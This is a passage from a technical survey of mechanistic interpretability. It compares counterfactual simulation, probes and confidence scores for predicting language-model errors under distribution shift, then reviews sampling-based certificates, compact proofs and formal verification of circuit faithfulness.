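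The reworded Harry Potter request is one of the weak cases for counterfactual simulation, whose AUC fell from 0.919 on the original prompts to 0.772 on the reworded ones. Its lead of 0.033 over the best confidence score was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.056 across three samples of the data. With longer passages, confidence was clearly better. For the multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues point out that the subjects have little in common except their format. The high-level model therefore tracks only the position of the chosen option and leaves out how the network chooses it.

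An AUC of 0.77 is also less useful in practice, where wrong answers are much rarer than in the balanced test sets. A predictor with that AUC might flag 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If the model is right 92% of the time, as it was on the reworded requests, a user would have to check about a third of all answers to cover those flagged, and only about 17% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

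### What the choice of shifts leaves open

Huang and colleagues changed only details that the high-level model treats as irrelevant, and they selected changes that noticeably lowered accuracy. They chose prompts on which the model did well but not perfectly, and excluded answers they could not classify as right or wrong. The results therefore apply to shifts that make the model less reliable at the same task. They don't show what happens when a third name or a longer list changes the task.

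Selecting shifts that lower accuracy probably favoured counterfactual simulation. In an extra experiment on cities, each prompt gave two worked examples from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. The choice of country changed how often the model was right:

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
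| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell from its original 90%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors equally well. Confidence was much less informative with examples from Suriname, while counterfactual simulation worked as well as before. (The AUCs for Suriname match those for different worked examples in the main results, but there the paper lists the model's accuracy as 78%.) Counterfactual simulation is therefore most useful when a shift causes many errors, and a user may not know in advance whether it will.

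A high AUC also doesn't show that the abstraction holds on the new inputs, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every right answer scored 60% and every wrong answer 55%, AUC would be 1, even though 40% of the swaps from correctly answered inputs failed. Flagging low-scoring answers for checking also requires a cut-off, and one that suits the original inputs may not suit the shifted ones.

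### IIA and the ability to predict errors

If causal variables predict errors because the model uses them, an alignment map with a higher IIA should predict errors better. Huang and colleagues tested this on IOI and the city task by fitting maps of different sizes at different places in the network. AUC generally rose with IIA, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors on shifted inputs poorly.

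They suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right. For example, an early layer might store the name of the city in the question. Copying the name into another prompt would change the country in the answer, so IIA would be high. But the name would be stored just as clearly when the model retrieves the wrong country. A variable can predict errors only if the model sometimes fails to compute it.

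IIA also can't rank alignment maps that all pass every test. *Whose Effect Is It?* examined 1,103 cases in which a direction found by DAS had an inflated effect where the network reads out its answer. In 317 of these, both the direction and a copy of the network's entire state gave the right output on every test pair, so accuracy could not reveal the inflation. Huang and colleagues recommend using AUC as a second criterion when two maps have similar IIA.

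### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a harder problem. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and judged with a single "yes" or "no" whether each was correct. The researchers used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controls this verdict, and tested whether the subspace could predict when the verdict was right. The table gives the AUC averaged over shifts between Python, C++ and Java.

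| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

In Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best method without causal variables by a statistically significant average of 0.04. In gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. The methods also did not transfer reliably between two sets of programming problems. When Campos and colleagues fitted them on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5 in Qwen3-Coder, while confidence scored 0.552. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

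These results only partly replicate the original ones, but the models were also much worse at the task. The average of each model's accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on incorrect ones was between 57% and 74%, whereas Llama was right on at least 90% of the original prompts in every task except multiple choice. Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model solves the task systematically, and these models may not judge code that way. The variable also represents the model's verdict, not whether the program works, so a clear but mistaken "yes" would pass the check.

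Part of the success in Qwen3-Coder came from recognising difficult problems. If a model judges all ten programs for one problem correctly and all ten for another incorrectly, a score that only identifies the problem will have an AUC of 1. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods had an AUC of about 0.62 in Qwen3-Coder when the language changed, so the causal methods did no better than the others. The causal methods would help a user decide which problems need more checking, but not which verdicts to distrust within a problem.

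Value probing, which uses no swaps, did just as well as counterfactual simulation in Qwen3-Coder, but much worse in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. The choice of subspace did matter in Qwen3-Coder, where the subspace found by DAS had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 under a change of language, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random subspaces of the same size.

A user can't tell from IIA alone whether a subspace will predict errors. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, subspaces with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95 predicted errors no better than random subspaces. Subspaces in two earlier layers did better than random ones, even though their IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64. In Qwen3-Coder, subspaces with an IIA of 0.95 remained useful for predicting errors.

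### Does prediction require a causal role?

Huang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a later paper on probes, fits this explanation. It reports that the features that matter most to a probe overlap only weakly with those that affect the model's output. Removing the shared features changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe. A probe that relies on features with little effect on the output could easily fail when a shift changes how those features relate to the answer.

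But a feature with a causal role may not work on a wide range of inputs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied directions that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Some worked across many kinds of statement and others on only one. Adding the specific directions to the model's activations increased its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while adding the general direction slightly worsened performance. This counts against a general rule that causal features transfer best, though it doesn't contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who selected variables by their effect under swaps.

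A feature can predict a behaviour even when it works against that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of parentheses. In the training data, checking only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match gave the same answers as checking that they are also properly nested. The two rules disagree on "))((", which has matching numbers but is not properly nested.

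Networks with attention heads that tracked violations of nesting on familiar inputs usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. However, when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head followed the rule more often, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar inputs were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

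This is good evidence that a feature can be predictive without supporting the behaviour it predicts. But the prediction was about which rule a network follows, not which of its answers are wrong. It also relied on comparing many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs the researchers already knew, and such a collection rarely exists for a large language model.

The same experiment produced a trained counterpart to the twin with the extra neuron. Some single-layer networks judged unfamiliar sequences by their first symbol alone. On familiar sequences, this heuristic would have been right only 75% of the time, but the networks were right at least 99% of the time, so they can't have judged those sequences the same way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Counterfactual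 simulation could miss such an error if the variable had the right value and the heuristic overrode it later. The swap would insert that value into a familiar run, where the heuristic is inactive, and the output would match the prediction based on the input. Comparing the output with the network's own answer to the new input would reveal the error.

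## What certificates cover: sampling guarantees and proofs

A certificate is a bound on error or disagreement over a stated set of inputs. It holds either with a stated probability, if researchers derive it from randomly chosen tests, or with mathematical certainty, if they prove it from the network's weights. Error predictors such as counterfactual simulation rank a network's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but they don't bound how many are wrong.

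### Sampling from a declared population

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score such as IIA as an unknown average, much as a pollster treats the share of voters who support a party. Before testing, the researcher declares a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Z$ between 0 and 1 for each test. For swaps, $Z$ can be 1 if the network and the high-level model disagree and 0 if they agree. The fidelity

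$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}[Z]$$

is then the IIA over the declared population.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a number of independent tests that is enough to bring the measured average within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.689 divided by 0.0002, or about 18,400 tests. A half-width of 0.05 requires only 738 tests, while 0.001 requires 1.8 million. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs.

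The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. But people often check the results after 100 tests, again after 500, and stop once the score seems good. Each check is another chance to get an interval that misses the true value, so the overall risk of a miss exceeds 5%. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and guarantee with 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true value.

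One way to construct confidence intervals that stay valid however long testing continues is to divide the total error probability, $\delta = 5\%$, among the tests, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at test $n$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many tests. After 5,000 tests the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for an interval computed only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. It takes about 139,000 tests to reach 0.01.

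A betting method needs far fewer tests when results vary little. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every test at odds that are fair if $m$ is correct. If $m$ is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the researcher can reject every $m$ for which the gambler reaches that amount. When nearly all tests agree, a gambler betting against a low fidelity soon reaches it. In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of tests needed for a certificate by a factor of 10 to 30.

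### One abstraction under mild and severe swaps

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The high-level models were smaller networks that kept only part of the second hidden layer. The test has the same form as before, although these models are not algorithms that a person could follow. Each test takes two images, swaps each kept coordinate with probability $p$, and compares the two networks' predictions.

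| How the smaller network gets its 256 coordinates | Fidelity at $p = 0.1$ | Fidelity at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the neurons that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merges neurons using learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random neurons | 0.954 | 0.521 |

On average, 26 of the 256 coordinates come from the other image when $p$ is 0.1, and 128 when it is 0.5. For the smaller network in the top row, the betting method took 64 tests to certify a fidelity above 0.90 at $p = 0.1$, while the Hoeffding intervals took 1,141. At $p = 0.5$ the interval is 0.689 ± 0.046, so further testing could not raise the certificate above 0.90. Both results are correct, but they apply to different populations of swaps.

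The milder test is also easy to pass. A smaller network that kept 256 random neurons reached 0.954 and was certified above 0.90 after 249 tests, so such a certificate is weak evidence that the choice of neurons matters. But the more severe test replaces half of the layer, which may produce activations that no single image would. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

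A certificate's meaning also depends on how the score is defined. In the IOI experiments on GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. The average was between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting method certified that it exceeded 0.95 for every circuit. Because the method requires scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as 100%. A circuit that exceeds 100% on many prompts could therefore get a certificate of nearly perfect recovery.

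These guarantees apply to an explanation the researcher chose before sampling. Someone who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one should use an error probability of 0.05/144 for each head. This raises the planned number of tests per head from 18,400 to about 43,300.

### Failures that sampling can miss

Once failures appear, a researcher may want to try more interventions like them, but a plain average would then overstate the failure rate. Asiaee proposes drawing each intervention from the declared distribution with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise from a distribution designed to find failures. The researcher then multiplies each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under this mixture.

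Suppose that one type of swap makes up 1% of the declared distribution, that $\alpha$ is 0.3, and that the search proposes only this type. Swaps of this type then make up 30.7% of the tests, but each counts as 1/30.7 of a test. The weighted average has the same expected value as an unweighted average over samples from the declared distribution, so the certificate still describes a population in which such swaps make up 1%. The search may find examples of failure, but it doesn't make the certificate stricter about them.

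In Asiaee's comparison, a search that learned from earlier failures took more tests than ordinary sampling. It took a median of 118 tests to show that one abstraction's fidelity was below 0.70, while ordinary sampling took 88. To certify that another abstraction's fidelity was above 0.90, the search took a median of 3,800 tests and ordinary sampling took 1,217.

The search also changes only the interventions. Inputs still come from the declared distribution, so a failing group that contains one input in a million remains that rare in the tests. If a failing group accounts for 1 in 10,000 tests, 18,400 random tests have a 16% chance of missing it. The 64 tests that certified a fidelity above 0.90 had a 53% chance of missing a group that made up 1% of tests. A researcher who sees no failures in $n$ tests can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

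If the input distribution later shifts within the support, a user can replace the measured IIA with the certified lower limit in the density-ratio bounds.

### A proof that covers every input

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy for small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the theorem for each network is that its accuracy over all of them is at least some number $b$.

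The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. They used this structure to shorten the proof. Fix the largest number in the sequence and the last number, which determines how the head distributes its attention. A wrong answer beats the right one only if

$$\sum_{i} e^{s_i}\,(v_i + d) > 0,$$

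where $s_i$ is the attention score of position $i$, $v_i$ is the lead that the wrong answer gains when the head copies that position, and $d$ is the lead it gains directly from the last number.

Each position adds its own term to the sum. If we ignore word order, the sum for the sequence (50, 20, 10, 30) is the average of the sums for (50, 20, 20, 30) and (50, 10, 10, 30). If the network is right on both of those, both sums and their average are negative, so the network is also right on the original sequence. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, if we assume the worst possible order for each.

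| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The figures are averages over 151 networks. The 70.2% proof uses the fact that attention to a number hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, so a single worst case can cover all sufficiently small numbers. The loss comes from combining worst cases. If two terms depend on the same number, minimising them separately may assume that the number is 10 in one term and 50 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving most of the shared dependence into one term before minimising. Without that step, the bound drops to 34.9%.

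The proofs save more computation as the number of inputs grows. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5%.

These certificates cover inputs outside the training data, which included less than 2.5% of the possible sequences of four. They also extend to other distributions, because the proof bounds accuracy separately for different groups of sequences and a user can reweight the groups. But a 95.31% bound leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the average network is wrong on only about 13,000. The bound would be nearly useless to a user whose inputs came mainly from those 790,000.

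The theorem is about the network's answers, and it can be true without any explanation of the mechanism. Running the network on every input proves the highest bound on accuracy without an explanation. A good explanation allows a shorter proof, and a more faithful one tends to give a tighter bound for the same amount of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this link to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is.

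The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors accumulate in the bounds. The matrix that determines attention is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one. But when the researchers simplified each of the smaller matrices that produce it and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They also leave rounding errors in computer arithmetic to future work.

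### Circuits proved faithful over a region

Neural-network verifiers are programs that prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to find circuits in image networks. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same image, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For a circuit $C$, a network $G$ and a region $\mathcal{Z}$, the statement they prove is

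$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f$ is the score for the correct class and everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The region consists of three images of the same class and every image that differs from one of them by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel.

The search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the statement. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checked only the three images.

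| Task | Components in the network | $\epsilon$ | Circuit size, three images checked | Share of these that hold over the region | Circuit size, region proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
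| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so most of the failed circuits were probably missing just a few components. The failures came from surprisingly small changes to the input. In the example Hadad and colleagues show from the object dataset, the altered image looks almost identical to the original.

Each region contains infinitely many images, but few that people would consider new. Another photograph of the same bird would normally differ by far more than 0.015 in many pixels, so it would fall outside the region. Enlarging the region soon makes the circuit uninformative. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ on handwritten digits, the average proved circuit contained 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. The tolerance is also fairly loose. In the digit experiment, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's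 by up to 2.0, so the proof does not guarantee that both choose the same digit. Hadad and colleagues also ran a digit experiment that required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up.

A second kind of proof covers a region of activations. The circuit's input is one of the three images, while the components outside the circuit can take any activations that some image in the region would produce in the full network. The verifier proves that the score stays within the tolerance. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting outside components to zero or to their averages passed this test. For objects and animals, a proved circuit took 90 minutes to find and kept about 66 of the 72 components.

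This is the closest of these proofs to an interchange intervention, because it covers infinitely many sources at once. But every swap should leave the output almost unchanged, as in causal scrubbing when an activation lies outside the hypothesis, so the proof does not test whether changing a variable changes the answer as an algorithm predicts.

A circuit that is faithful on every possible input may not be unique. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines six components by exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component equals $x_2$, two equal $x_1$, two equal "$x_1$ exclusive-or $x_2$", and the last is always 0, so the network's output is always $x_2$. A circuit with only the first component is perfectly faithful, but so is one that combines one copy of $x_1$ with one copy of "$x_1$ exclusive-or $x_2$", and the two circuits have no component in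 common.

Some recent work applies proofs to larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about the internal mechanisms of pretrained transformers from a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead covers a finite list of 1,280 prompts, on which it verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks in a model at the scale of GPT-2. This verification required removing the model's normalisation steps and replacing some of its attention heads with short programs, so the certificate applies to the altered model.

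*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a method for finding circuits makes the same decisions about components after a limited number of edits to its dataset. This reduces the worry that a circuit depends on a few particular examples, but the circuit can still fail on new inputs.

### Eliminating every rival on a list

Certificates based on sampling cannot cover inputs outside the support. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, cover such inputs by assuming that the correct causal model is on a list of candidates. Their method looks for an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, tries it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. If the correct model was on the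 list, the remaining candidates must also agree with the system on every permitted intervention, including untested ones.

In the five-variable puzzle, suppose the list contains "the output copies $X_1$" and "the output copies $X_2$". Both fit (0,0) and (1,1), but they disagree on (1,0). If the network outputs 1 there, only "copies $X_1$" remains, and the certificate correctly covers (0,1) without a test. Now suppose the network is the twin with the extra neuron. It outputs 0 on (1,0), so only "copies $X_2$" remains. That hypothesis predicts 1 on (0,1), but the twin outputs 0 there too. The method would stop with a false certificate because the twin was not on the list.

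Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 18 networks that read three handwritten digits. The first digit determines whether the network should use the left or right digit, and the answer is whether that digit is at least 5. In the available images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can succeed by using either shape or colour. The interventions recolour or exchange digits, producing images that never occur in the data. Each intervention is measured, for example by how much the colour changes, and the certificate covers all permitted interventions up to a chosen limit.

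With a cost limit of 0.5, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The surviving candidates then had to predict the network's output probability to within 0.05. The correct model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and in those cases every certificate held when the researchers checked all permitted interventions. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were false.

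Three further networks, which are among the 18 but not counted in the 96%, show how a false certificate can arise. In each, one internal unit seemed to represent the first digit, but a separate pathway actually determined where the network looked. The unit mattered in every candidate, so testing it would not have helped the method choose between them. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit to 1, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. The networks were also unusually easy to study because the researchers had built them with a single unit for each digit and did not need to learn an alignment map.

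### From a tested mechanism to an untested input

Researchers often hope that a mechanism found on tested inputs will predict what a network does on others. That argument has at least four premises:

1. The measured agreement is close to the true rate in the population that the tests came from.
2. The network and the algorithm agree on those tests because the network computes its answers through the activations that the alignment map picks out.
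3. On the new input, those activations carry the value that the algorithm gives the variable.
4. On the new input, the rest of the network turns that value into an answer as the algorithm does, and nothing else overrides it.

The conclusion that the network will give the algorithm's answer to the new input follows from the last two premises alone. The facts about the tested inputs support those premises only if we also assume that the network treats the new input the same way as the tested ones. Either premise can fail even after perfect tests, as happened on (1,0) in the five-variable puzzle, where the chain had the wrong value and the twin had the right value but it was overridden.

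Asiaee's confidence sequences supply the premise about measurement. Asiaee states explicitly that they solve an estimation problem and do not establish whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. If the new input is drawn at random from the declared population, the certificate also limits the average chance of failure, but it doesn't show whether the abstraction fails on that input.

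None of these certificates establishes that the network uses the proposed mechanism. The exclusive-or example shows that a circuit can be faithful on every input without being the only explanation, and Khanzadeh and colleagues have to assume that the right explanation is on their list. Evidence for this premise comes from other experiments, such as comparing a trained network with a random one or removing a subspace to see whether performance drops.

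Counterfactual simulation can check whether a variable has the expected value on a new input, but only after the network has processed that input. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues can cover both the variable's value and its use in advance, within the cost limit and if the list is complete. The circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues supply part of the premise about use by showing that, within the region, the parts of the network outside the circuit cannot change the score by more than the tolerance. They do not establish what the circuit computes, so they do not show whether its variables have the right values.

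Gross and colleagues don't need any assumptions about tests, because they derive the answers from the weights. For each sequence that their bound counts as correct, they prove that the head attends strongly enough to the largest number and that the network's other parts cannot reverse the result. This rules out a hidden switch like the one in the twin without assuming anything about how training works.

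For IOI in GPT-2 small, a researcher could certify the IIA on a declared set of prompts with a few thousand swaps, but a guarantee for all names would require a proof about the weights. The model's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 items, so a proof that checked every combination of three would have to cover about $10^{14}$ cases. It would also have to control the unexplained errors across 12 layers, and Gross and colleagues lost their bound when they simplified the matrices of a single attention head.
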